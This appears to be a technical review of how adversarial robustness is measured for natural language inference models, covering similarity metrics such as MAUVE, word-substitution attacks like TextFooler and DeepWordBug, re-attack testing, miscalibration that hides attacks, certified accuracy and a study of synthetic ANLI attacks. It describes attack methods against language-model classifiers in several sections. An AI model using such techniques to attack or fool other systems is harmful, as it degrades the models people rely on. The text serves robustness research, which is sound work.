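An edited set could end up far from its source if the embedding reflects odd phrasing such as "commenced out", because the edits could then all shift in the same direction, towards bins for unnatural text. The default version of MAUVE may fail to detect such phrasing. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted errors in texts and found that MAUVE with GPT-2 embeddings was insensitive to those at the beginning or in the middle.

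Yuan and colleagues used a different similarity score to study a similar case in toxicity detection instead of NLI. They took online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, added typos and distracting sentences with an automatic attack, and had three annotators remove items whose label no longer fitted. The edited set scored 95 out of 100 for similarity to the original dataset. A model trained on the original comments got 87% right on ordinary test comments and 57% on the edited ones. The low accuracy is partly because the attack was built to find failures. Even so, the case shows that a set can score as very similar to the training data and be hard for the model.

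### Similar inputs with different labels

MAUVE compares only the texts in two labelled datasets. It therefore measures differences in the distribution over inputs, $p(x)$, but not in the rule or tendency that links inputs to labels, $p(y \mid x)$.

MAUVE compares only the texts, so it can miss large differences in the labels. If we copy the R1 test set and change every label, so that entailment becomes contradiction, contradiction becomes neutral and neutral becomes entailment, MAUVE between the two sets is 1 because the texts are identical. But a model that gets everything right on the original scores 0% on the copy. If we instead shuffle the labels at random, the same model scores about 33%, and MAUVE is still 1.

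Real attack sets have a milder version of this problem. Only about half of the TextFooler edits that Sinha and colleagues checked still had a correct label. Correcting all the wrong labels would greatly change what a model learns from the set, but it wouldn't change any similarity score based on the texts alone.

A score computed only on hypotheses also misses differences in the premises that change the label. For example, the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise about two dogs in a field but contradicts one about a deserted street.

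High similarity between the attacks and the training data doesn't by itself show that similarity explains the robustness gains. A model benefits from familiar inputs only if the test labels depend on them in the same way as in training. Low similarity also doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on both sets. A set of legal hypotheses and a set about films would have a low MAUVE score, but if "not" goes with contradiction in both, a model trained on one can use that surface cue on the other.

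Some direct evidence from ANLI indicates that similarity between inputs is a poor guide to whether they are similarly difficult. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) ran a dozen language models on 1,200 ANLI test items and asked which items the models tended to get right or wrong together. Similarity between the original writers' explanations of why the model erred accounted for the pattern, while similarity between the items' texts did not. The comparison was within one test set, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of training data, but it suggests that two attacks can exploit the same weakness even when their texts have little in common.

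### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Another approach is to test whether a classifier can learn to tell which set a text came from. In the procedure from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), one takes equally many examples from each set, labels them 0 or 1 by set, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$ for $n$ held-out examples. For 1,000 examples that is 1.6 points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is evidence of a difference at the usual 5% level.

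The result is easier to interpret than a MAUVE score, and researchers can inspect the examples that the classifier was most confident about to see what distinguished them. The classifier also learns for itself which features matter. In Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network detected the difference between machine-learning papers from two subject categories in every trial, with about 200 test examples.

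The classifier test's main drawback here is that it can be too sensitive. A classifier could probably separate R3 from R1 easily, because their premises come from different kinds of text. It might well separate TextFooler edits from their originals through words like "Monsieur", even if MAUVE puts the two sets close together. High accuracy in either case would not mean that the two sets require different reasoning. With small samples, the test is not sensitive enough. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that part of the data must be used for training, and that counting right and wrong answers makes the test weak at detecting real differences.

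Unlike MAUVE, the method extends easily to labels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also use it to test whether two variables are related, by having the classifier distinguish real pairs from pairs with one side shuffled. For NLI, we could give the classifier the premise, the hypothesis and the label. If two sets have the same texts but different labels, the classifier can score above 50% accuracy only by learning something about which labels fit which premise-hypothesis pairs, so a classifier that is bad at inference could miss the difference entirely.

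### Counting shared words and premises

The simplest measure counts what two texts have in common. If $A_N(x)$ is the set of all runs of $N$ consecutive words (n-grams) in text $x$, the Jaccard similarity of two texts is

$$\frac{|A_N(x) \cap A_N(x')|}{|A_N(x) \cup A_N(x')|}.$$

The original hypothesis about Sir John Peebles and TextFooler's edit of it contain ten distinct words between them and share six, so their similarity is 0.6. Comparing three-word runs instead of single words lowers the similarity to 0.2, because replacing a word changes every run that contained it.

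Overlap detects copying well, whereas embeddings can confuse a copied passage with a different one on the same topic. Copying, including shared premises, is the most obvious kind of leak between training and test data in NLI. Yuan and colleagues, for example, had to remove ANLI examples from DocNLI before they could compare the two datasets. A set of TextFooler edits shares all its premises with its source, so an overlap check would immediately flag a test set made by editing training hypotheses.

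Word overlap misses the similarity between paraphrases, and between sentences that follow the same pattern with different names. It also gives equal weight to harmless and harmful changes. In the hypothesis about the film "Aama", changing "movie" to "film" is harmless and changing "director" to "headmaster" is harmful, but either change alone gives a word overlap of 0.8. When Pillutla and colleagues replaced the embeddings in MAUVE with n-gram overlap, its correlation with people's judgments of how human a text seemed fell from 0.86 to 0.50.

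### Comparing averages, as in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues used sentence embeddings to choose test sets for BOSS, a benchmark of how well models perform on data unlike their training data. They were concerned that earlier work had often tested models on data too similar to the training set. They embedded every text with SimCSE, a model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. They then averaged the embeddings in each dataset and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages, multiplied by 100. For NLI, they embedded only the premises and switched to a version of SimCSE that had not been trained on NLI data, since that training could have biased the comparison.

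They then trained T5-large, a mid-sized language model, on MNLI and tested it on the other datasets. These are the results for the datasets that use all three labels.

| Test set | Similarity of premises to MNLI | Accuracy after training on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI itself | 100 | 89.4% |
| WANLI (written by GPT-3 around difficult patterns in MNLI) | 85.2 | 63.3% |
| CB (sentences with embedded clauses, from news, fiction and conversation) | 68.1 | 63.4% |
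| SNLI (photo captions) | 47.4 | 87.3% |
| ANLI, all rounds | 16.3 | 36.2% |
| ContractNLI (legal contracts) | 3.6 | 37.1% |

The measure takes little compute and detects differences in topic and source well. The model does worst on the two datasets least like MNLI, scoring little better than chance. But an average does not measure how varied a collection is. A collection that is half about football and half about tax could have nearly the same average as one about the tax affairs of football clubs. Because the measure uses only the premises, it also cannot detect attacks on the hypothesis. A set of TextFooler edits to hypotheses would score 100 against its source, provided each original contributed the same number of edits.

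Datasets with similar premises can differ in how their hypotheses relate to their labels. WANLI's premises are much closer to MNLI's than SNLI's are, yet the model's accuracy is 24 points lower on WANLI than on SNLI. How people and GPT-3 produced the hypotheses probably explains the gap. Crowdworkers wrote the SNLI and MNLI hypotheses in much the same way, so the hypotheses probably relate to the labels similarly in both datasets, and contain similar cues. WANLI uses the same kinds of text as MNLI but concentrates on patterns that make the label hard to predict.

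## How similarity between training and test attacks raises the score

A model's accuracy on an adversarial test set is an average over its items. If adversarial training helps much more on items that resemble the training attacks than on other items, the gain depends heavily on what share of the test items resemble those attacks.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that training raises a model's accuracy from 30% to 70% on items like the training attacks, and from 30% to 32% on all other items. If $s$ is the share of similar items in the test set, the gain in points is

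$$40s + 2(1-s).$$

The same model gains 36.2 points on a test in which 90% of the items are similar to the training attacks, but only 5.8 points when 10% are. Someone who saw only the larger figure would probably call the model robust, although its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks is 32%, slightly below the chance level of 33%.

In practice similarity is a matter of degree and nobody knows $s$, so we can't simply solve for the two gains. There are four ways in which a test can end up easier than new attacks would be:

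1. The same attack method produces the training and test examples.
2. The test items are edited copies of items the model trained on, or share a premise with them.
3. The test attacks targeted an older model, which makes them easier for any new one.
4. Cues that reveal the label survive the edit.

An outdated attack set raises scores even without adversarial training, so the increase isn't strictly a similarity effect, although the two look the same in a results table.

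### The same attack in training and testing

The early evidence for adversarial training on NLI comes from training and testing with the same attack. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler edits of SNLI training pairs, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose only from 4.0% to 8.3%, and the share of words that the attack changed rose from 18.5% to 20.1%. These results are evidence only about future TextFooler attacks, although in 2019 Jin and colleagues presented the retraining as a way to make models more robust to future attacks.

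In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) call results of this kind "hardly surprising" and point out that most studies had gone no further. We need to run other attacks on the same model to find out how much of a gain is specific to one attack. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this with film reviews. They trained DeBERTa on examples from DeepWordBug, which alters characters within words, and then ran four attacks on the trained model.

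| Attack at test time | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained on DeepWordBug examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 37.4% |
| PWWS (replaces words with synonyms) | 20.4% | 26.1% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 22.4% |
| BAE (replaces words with BERT's suggestions) | 31.4% | 34.7% |

The gain was 17 points on the attack used in training and three to six points on the others, so roughly a quarter of it carried over. That is a meaningful amount, given that DeepWordBug changes characters and the other three attacks replace whole words.

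More robustness may carry over between closely related attacks. Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, including SNLI, using A2T, an attack similar to TextFooler that needs less computation, and a variant of A2T that takes its replacement words from BERT. Training on an attack cut that attack's success rate by up to 70%. Training on either version also lowered the success rate of the other and improved robustness to word-substitution attacks by other methods. This is good evidence that models learn more from adversarial training than the quirks of one attack. However, A2T and its variant use the same search and the same similarity filter, so transfer between them is a fairly easy test. Adding paraphrases to the training data, without using any attack, also made the models harder to attack in many cases, which suggests that some of the protection comes from more varied wording.

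Direct evidence on NLI shows that training on an attack helps a model resist that attack. The evidence for a large difference between familiar and unfamiliar attacks comes from film reviews, so a large difference on NLI is still an inference.

### Edited copies and shared premises

The effect of shared sources on NLI scores is also an inference, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a researcher makes 50 edits of each hypothesis, pools them, and sets aside a random 10% for testing. For each test item, about 44 of the other 49 edits of the same hypothesis will be in the training set. A program could find the training item with the same premise and the most words in common, and copy its label. Every edit inherits the label of its original, so the program would almost always match the recorded label without working out how the premise relates to the hypothesis. A neural network may not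 learn exactly this procedure, but training would favour something close to it.

Keeping all the edits of a hypothesis on one side of the split doesn't fully solve the problem. SNLI and MNLI have one hypothesis per label for each premise, so if two of the three are in the training data, a program can work out the label of the third by elimination. Splitting by premise is the safe choice. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took the equivalent precaution with film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, using different films for the training and development sets.

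Copying probably contributed little to Jin and colleagues' SNLI result, because they made the training edits from training pairs and ran the final attack on test pairs. That may be one reason their gain was only about four points.

### Attacks made for an older model

Direct evidence from NLI shows that attacks made for one model are easier for others. Jin and colleagues took SNLI edits that had fooled BERT and gave them to InferSent, which, like ESIM, is an older and weaker model. InferSent got 58.2% of them right. Because BERT got none of them right, replacing it with InferSent looks like an improvement of 58 points on that set. Yet InferSent is less accurate than BERT on ordinary pairs (84.3% against 89.4%), and when TextFooler attacks it directly, its accuracy falls to 3.5%, about as low as BERT's. In every pairing of BERT, InferSent and ESIM, none of which had adversarial training, the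 model that had not been the target got between 49% and 68% right.

Phang and colleagues found a similar effect without editing any examples. They removed easy examples from the MNLI and SNLI evaluation sets with AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on one model's embeddings and discards the examples they usually get right. They repeated this with embeddings from 18 different models. Filtering with stronger models left examples that were harder for all the models, and after filtering with the strongest, no model scored above 45% on what remained of MNLI. But a model did especially badly if it came from the same pretrained base as the one that supplied the embeddings, and the ranking of models changed depending on which model was used to filter.

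AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which annotators had disagreed. Scores on the filtered set therefore depend partly on predicting the majority label for these examples, and a model could get better at that without becoming more robust.

### Cues that survive the edit

TextFooler does not change stop words such as "none". Suppose that most training hypotheses containing "none" are contradictions. Adversarial training repeats these hypotheses with some of the other words changed, so "none" becomes a more reliable sign of the label than the words around it. If TextFooler also produced the test set, "none" is unchanged there too, and a model can gain accuracy by relying on it more.

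This is an inference from how the attack works, and the opposite effect is also possible. If the model relies on a noun or verb as a cue, TextFooler will probably replace that word early, and training on the altered examples may weaken that reliance. An experiment would have to measure which effect is larger, for instance with a classifier given only the hypothesis.

### A bound on error in a new domain

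Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general result about models that train on one distribution and face another. Call the training distribution the source, $S$, and the test distribution the target, $T$. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training could produce, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the two distributions. For every $h$ in $H$,

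$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error on data like the training data. The second depends on how different the inputs are:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|.$$

Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair, and calculating it requires no labels. Differences between the texts that don't affect any classifier in $H$ don't change $d$, so it isn't the same as a MAUVE score.

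The last term is the joint error of the best single classifier for both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H} \left[ \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \right].$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of $d$, that rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

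Adversarial training adds attacks to the source data. If the test attacks are similar to these, $d$ becomes smaller, and a model that fits its training data well should also have a low test error. If each of the bound's three terms is 0.05 (an invented value), the test error is at most 15%. If the same model is then tested on a distant set for which $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 0.6, the bound rises to 70%, which guarantees almost nothing. The model may still do well on the distant set, because the bound is only an upper limit, but its good result on the nearby test gives us little reason to expect that.

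The same inequality is also a reason to make the synthetic attacks in the training data resemble the ones that people will write later.

Wrong labels can raise or lower $\lambda$. Suppose the training labels are all correct, but 49% of the test edits have an outdated label, as in Sinha and colleagues' sample. A classifier that reads everything correctly then has no error on the training set and 49% error on the test set. Unless some other classifier can fit both sets of labels, $\lambda$ is large and the bound is weak. Now suppose the training set also contains edits with outdated labels. A classifier that keeps the original answer after every edit can then fit both sets, so $\lambda$ falls and the measured error can be low even though many of the answers are wrong. A small $\lambda$ requires only that the two sets have compatible labels, and those labels may be wrong in the same way.

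The theorem is a guide to reasoning here and can't supply an actual figure for BERT on ANLI. It covers classification with two labels, so NLI would have to become a choice between entailment and everything else. When we estimate $d$ from $m'$ unlabelled texts per distribution, the full theorem also adds a sampling term:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2 D \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $D$ is the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 texts from each set and a VC dimension of only 1,000, this term is over 15, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

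### Attacking each model afresh

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured how misleading a fixed attack set can be. They attacked one BERT model and saved the resulting examples as a fixed test set. They then trained two more copies of BERT, changing only the random seed, and tested them both on the saved examples and on new TextFooler attacks made against each copy.

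| Dataset and test | Original BERT | New seed, first copy | New seed, second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, saved attacks | 5.7% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| SST-2, re-attack | 5.7% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| IMDB, saved attacks | 3.5% | 76.6% | 76.2% |
| IMDB, re-attack | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

SST-2 and IMDB are both film-review datasets, and the experiments included no NLI data. Changing only the seed raised the score by 40 points on one dataset and 73 on the other, without improving robustness. A defence tested on saved attacks should at least have to beat an undefended model with a new seed. The effect seems smaller for human-written attacks, since Sinha and colleagues' new copy of BERT-Large still failed on most R1 items.

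Si and colleagues also found that models trained on adversarial examples did well on saved attacks and badly in a re-attack. In a TextFooler re-attack, this training raised BERT's accuracy from 3.0% to 9.0% on SST-2 and from 1.6% to 3.1% on IMDB. Their conclusion that ordinary adversarial training is ineffective seems too strong, because it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 25.5% to 44.6% in a re-attack on a set of news articles. In each case, the training and test examples came from the same attack method, so the models still had the advantage of having trained on that method, even though a re-attack meant they no longer faced outdated examples.

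It isn't always clear which kind of test a paper used. Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out, and they blame the ambiguity for some of the conflicting conclusions in the field. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) criticises earlier work that measured robustness only on ANLI, without attacking the new models.

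In *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which one model writes a short explanation of how the premise relates to the hypothesis, and a second model predicts the label from the explanation alone. They ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack afresh against each version of this system and against an ordinary BERT. Under TextFooler edits to the hypothesis, accuracy was 10.3% for the ordinary BERT and 16.3% for the best version with explanations. Under BERT-Attack with six candidate replacements per word, the figures were 9.2% and 16.1%. Accuracy on unedited pairs fell by about two points. The models never trained on attack examples, so similarity to training attacks can't explain these gains.

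### Gains that come from a failed search

A re-attack can still make a model look more robust than it is, because the attack may miss edits that would work. Raina and colleagues showed that extremely high or low confidence can hide the small changes in confidence that guide a search like TextFooler's.

A classifier produces a raw score $l_c$ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

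$$P(c) = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

The model's raw scores are divided by the temperature $T$, which is normally 1, before being converted to confidences. Suppose the three raw scores are 4, 2 and 1, and replacing a word lowers the first to 2.5. The model's confidence in its answer falls from 84% to 55%, which TextFooler uses to identify the word as important. If $T$ is 0.01, the confidence is 100% to more than 20 decimal places both before and after the replacement, so TextFooler can't use it to identify important words. The model's answers stay the same because dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest.

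Raina and colleagues did this to a DeBERTa model trained on film reviews, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. They then reversed the effect by choosing the temperature at which the model's confidence best fitted labelled validation examples. When they searched for attacks on this rescaled model and tried them on the original, accuracy fell back to 17.8%. The same problem arose by accident with an adversarial training method called DDi-AT, whose gradient normalisation made the model overconfident. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.5% before the correction and 18.4% after it, almost the same as that of a model without any defence.

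These experiments used film reviews, with checks on news articles and tweets. The paper's only NLI-style dataset is QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and it appears only in a later experiment on training at a high temperature. In that experiment, Raina and colleagues combined a training temperature of 200 with training on DeepWordBug examples. Accuracy on film reviews rose by two to five points under the three other attacks but fell slightly under DeepWordBug, from 37.4% to 36.4%. Testing only on DeepWordBug would not have shown the improvement, which is another reason to test on unfamiliar attacks.

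The explanation-based NLI models may have a related problem. If replacing a word leaves the explanation unchanged, the second model receives the same input and its confidence doesn't change. Adjusting the temperature wouldn't help, because there is no change to magnify. One could reuse attacks made for an undefended model, but Raina and colleagues found that such attacks understated the weakness of DDi-AT. Part of the six-point gain that Koulakos and colleagues report could therefore come from the attack search having less information to guide it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

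### Certified accuracy

A model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to other edits, so Jia and colleagues looked for a guarantee that covers every permitted edit at once. On SNLI, one of their two datasets, they allowed up to eight replacements for each word in the hypothesis, taken from the same kind of synonym embedding that TextFooler uses, and left the premise unchanged.

Interval bound propagation finds the range that each number representing a word could take across all permitted replacements. It then calculates the range of possible values at each layer of the network from the ranges in the previous layer. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case at the final layer, no combination of permitted replacements can change the prediction. The share of test examples that meet this condition is the certified accuracy. It is a lower limit on the true robust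 accuracy, because the ranges also include combinations of values that no real sentence would produce. Accuracy under a search-based attack is an upper limit, because a better search might find more errors.

These are the results on all 9,824 SNLI test examples, for a simple model that adds up word vectors and a somewhat stronger one that uses attention to compare the words of the two sentences.

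| Training | Model | Accuracy under attack (upper limit) | Certified accuracy (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Word vectors | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary | Attention | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| Random substitutions added | Word vectors | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| Random substitutions added | Attention | 70.8% | 1.4% |
| Certified | Word vectors | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Certified | Attention | 73.7% | 72.4% |

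Certified training, which minimises the worst-case loss directly, leaves a gap of only one or two points between the limits. It lowered the first model's accuracy on unedited pairs from 83% to 79%. For the attention model trained on random substitutions, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%. Such ranges are often far too wide for models that weren't trained to keep them narrow, so this one doesn't show that the model is fragile. SNLI hypotheses are often short enough to check every combination of substitutions directly. If three words have eight replacements each, there are only $9^3 = 729$ versions of the sentence.

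The guarantee holds only for this family of edits. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 24,389 have no permitted replacement, so the certificate doesn't cover any change to them. Nor does it cover a new hypothesis like those ANLI writers produce. The guarantee also depends on the replacements preserving the label. Jia and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which people judged that they did, but the embedding is clearly imperfect. One can get from "good" to "terrible" by moving repeatedly from a word to one of its neighbours, so they allow only one replacement per word, chosen relative to the original sentence. If a permitted replacement changed the correct label, as replacing "kid" with "girl" can, the certificate would guarantee the original label, which would now be wrong.

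*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds give no usable result for BERT because they widen exponentially with network depth. They therefore can't certify BERT-Large or RoBERTa, the models that ANLI's writers attacked.

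## What happened when models were trained on synthetic ANLI attacks

Sinha and colleagues tested whether synthetic attacks can protect an NLI model against human ones. They treated R1, the first round of ANLI, as existing human attacks and R2 and R3 as future ones. They generated synthetic attacks from the R1 data, trained BERT-Large on them, and checked whether this gave higher accuracy on R2 and R3 than training on the human R1 data alone. They also measured how closely each synthetic set resembled R2.

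Sinha and colleagues released the first version of the paper in October 2023 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. BERT-Large dates from 2018 and T5, the language model that wrote the attacks, from 2019, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

### The design

The experiment had three stages of training.

1. Train BERT-Large on SNLI and MNLI. This base classifier got 21% right on the R1 test set.
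2. Train it further on the 16,946 human-written R1 examples. Its R1 accuracy rose to 44.1%, and this is the baseline that synthetic data had to beat.
3. Generate synthetic hypotheses from the R1 training examples, around 50 for each human one, and train on those as well.

The synthetic examples kept the original premises and changed only the hypotheses. Sinha and colleagues wanted any improvement to come from imitating attackers, not from using a stronger model, so they looked for a generator no more capable than the classifier. T5 roughly meets that condition, with 91% accuracy on MNLI against 89% for BERT-Large, but a small part of the gain could still come from T5 being better at the task.

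### Direct Imitation and ICE

Direct Imitation (DI) trains T5 to write the attacker's hypothesis when given the premise and the label. If $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the tokens of the human hypothesis, $p$ is the premise and $y$ is the label, training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(w_k \mid p, y, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}).$$

T5 then generates up to 100 new hypotheses for each R1 training example. DI can produce a new sentence, whereas TextFooler can only swap words in an existing one. But the method does not check that the new sentence fits its label.

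Imitation plus Controlled Exploration (ICE) adds a second component to keep the labels correct. It works as follows.

1. Train T5 on R1 to do two things: write a hypothesis for a premise, and predict the label of a premise-hypothesis pair.
2. Freeze T5 and train a small linear classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. Give T5 an R1 premise and a target label. Before each new token, adjust T5's parameters in ten small steps so that the linear classifier gives the target label a higher probability. Then let T5 produce the token.
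4. When the hypothesis is complete, restore the original T5 and go on to the next example.

The linear classifier is weak, with 71% accuracy on MNLI, and adversarial examples are designed to be hard to label. To address this, Sinha and colleagues generated from the same R1 examples that T5 and the classifier had trained on, so the classifier had already learned their labels. This creates a risk that T5 will repeat its training data. They report that it often memorises whole examples or phrases, but that certain generation settings make it recombine them instead.

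ICE produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from two hypotheses in R1, "The Nassau County population increased from 2010 to 2016" and "The Crystal Mountain Resort is a tourist destination." Other outputs make little sense. One neutral example is "There are at least several teams in life", and its label counts as correct because the premise, about a Pakistani cricketer, neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

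### The comparison sets

Sinha and colleagues compared DI and ICE with five other synthetic sets. Two came from the word-substitution attacks TextFooler and BERT-Attack. A third came from CT-GAN, in which a T5 model learns to write hypotheses that fool a BERT-Large classifier, and the classifier then trains on them. After ten rounds, CT-GAN mostly copied phrases from the premise. Copying works for entailment but produces badly wrong examples for the other labels, such as a sentence taken word for word from the premise and labelled a contradiction. Sinha and colleagues suspect that training on these examples teaches a model to reject entailment when the premise states the hypothesis outright.

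The last two sets came from running DI and ICE on SNLI and MNLI instead of R1. They are the most useful controls because they were generated with the same methods but imitate ordinary examples rather than attacks.

| Training data added to the baseline | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SNLI, MNLI and human R1 data only) | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler edits of R1 | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
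| BERT-Attack edits of R1 | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN from R1 | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| DI from SNLI and MNLI | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE from SNLI and MNLI | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| DI from R1 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE from R1 | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Only DI and ICE trained on R1 beat the baseline in every round. The results are averages over three runs, and ICE's results varied much more than DI's. ICE's standard error on R2 was 2.9 points, so its 4.3-point lead over DI there may be due to chance.

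### How much of the gain goes beyond chance

The baseline scores slightly below chance on R2 and clearly below it on R3, so a model could improve on both by guessing. ICE trained on SNLI and MNLI scores between 33.5% and 33.9% on all three rounds, about what guessing would get, yet it beats the baseline by 1.2 points on R2 and 4.1 points on R3. By the paper's criterion of improved accuracy on future rounds, this model is more robust than the baseline.

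A better measure of the R1-based methods is how far they exceed 33.3%.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI, gain over baseline | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.8 |
| DI, margin above chance | 14.9 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| ICE, gain over baseline | 6.0 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| ICE, margin above chance | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.6 |

On R3, about four points of each method's gain only bring the model up to chance. The remaining six to seven points are much larger than the sampling error of random guessing on 1,200 items. On R2, almost all of the gain is above chance. The improvement from imitating R1 attacks is therefore real, but on R3 it is closer to seven points than the eleven that Sinha and colleagues report.

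The same table gives mixed evidence on whether similarity between training and test data inflates the scores. The gains from DI and ICE are smallest on R1, but they should be largest there if the methods had taught the model only the peculiarities of that round. However, the baseline had already learned from the human R1 data, which left less to gain. Accuracy relative to chance fits the similarity explanation better, because both methods score much higher on R1 than on the other rounds. R2 also takes its premises from Wikipedia, as R1 does. The most common three-word phrases in the DI training data include "film directed by", "best known for" and "the 2010 census", which are typical of Wikipedia articles and rare in photo captions. Part of the advantage over the SNLI and MNLI versions could therefore come from more training on this kind of text.

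The DI and ICE models may have learned to avoid the answers they used to give, but this alone can't explain their results. Training on the synthetic sets would reward avoidance, because the baseline classifier was wrong on 87% of the DI hypotheses and 88% of the ICE hypotheses whose labels Sinha and colleagues had confirmed. A model that always avoided the baseline's answer and chose at random between the other two would score only about 34% on R2, 35% on R3 and 12% on MNLI. The DI and ICE models score 69% and 66% on MNLI.

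Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1 and R2 as the known attacks and only R3 held out. The baseline scored 38.4% on R3, already above chance. Accuracy rose to 42.3% with DI data and 42.8% with ICE data. These gains of about four points are smaller than those in the main experiment but more convincing, because a return to chance can't have produced them. They report no standard errors for this experiment, and on a test of 1,200 items a four-point difference is about twice the sampling error.

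Adding 45,000 human-written R2 examples to the baseline's training data raised R3 accuracy from 29.4% to 38.4%, while adding synthetic data made from R1 alone raised it to about 40%. Either imitating R1 attacks is a remarkably efficient way to train, or almost any reasonable extra training on ANLI-like text improves a model that starts with such low accuracy.

### Similarity to R2

Sinha and colleagues measured similarity with MAUVE, which scores two sets of texts from 0 to 1. They used RoBERTa embeddings and random samples of 1,000 texts. The TextFooler edits were closer to R2 than DI's hypotheses were. Yet training on the TextFooler edits lowered R2 accuracy by 4.6 points, while training on DI's hypotheses raised it by 6.6 points. ICE's hypotheses were both close to R2 and useful in training. Sinha and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks' similarity to future attacks doesn't predict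 their usefulness in training.

The TextFooler edits score high on MAUVE because they keep most of the wording of R1, which came from the same collection process as R2. ICE's examples also resemble R2 because they reuse phrases that human attackers wrote. DI generates new sentences, so its examples are less similar to R2. MAUVE here mostly reflects how much of the original wording each method keeps, which has little to do with whether the new examples have correct labels or require the same inferences as R2.

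The experiment doesn't show whether similarity between test and training data inflates scores, because it didn't compare the same model on test sets that differed only in that similarity.

### Why TextFooler is a poor test case

The claim about similarity depends heavily on the TextFooler result, and that training run went badly wrong. Sinha and colleagues also tested several of their classifiers on ordinary examples.

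| Classifier | R1 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (SNLI and MNLI) | 21% | 90% | 86% |
| Base + human R1 data | 44% | 82% | 77% |
| The same + TextFooler edits | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| The same + DI from R1 | 48% | 74% | 69% |
| The same + ICE from R1 | 51% | 75% | 66% |

The classifier trained on TextFooler edits could no longer do its original task, scoring 7% where guessing gets about 33%. To pick a wrong label for nearly every pair, a model must still have some way of telling which label is right, so the classifier had not simply forgotten NLI.

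Wrong labels in the training data probably don't explain this. Just over half of the TextFooler edits had correct labels, so the correct label was the most common. Edits often turn an entailment into a neutral pair. This could confuse a model about neutral pairs, but it shouldn't make the model get entailments and contradictions wrong too.

Two other explanations seem more plausible. The training set may have consisted mostly of edits that had fooled a classifier, which would train the model to avoid the answer it would otherwise give. If it always avoided the baseline's answer and picked randomly from the other two, it would score about 9% on SNLI, 12% on MNLI, and 28%, 34% and 35% on the three ANLI rounds. The actual scores were roughly similar, at 13%, 7%, 24%, 28% and 30%. Alternatively, the TextFooler data may have numbered the three labels differently from the test sets, which would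 make even a competent model seem to get nearly every answer wrong. The paper lists the scores but doesn't discuss the collapse.

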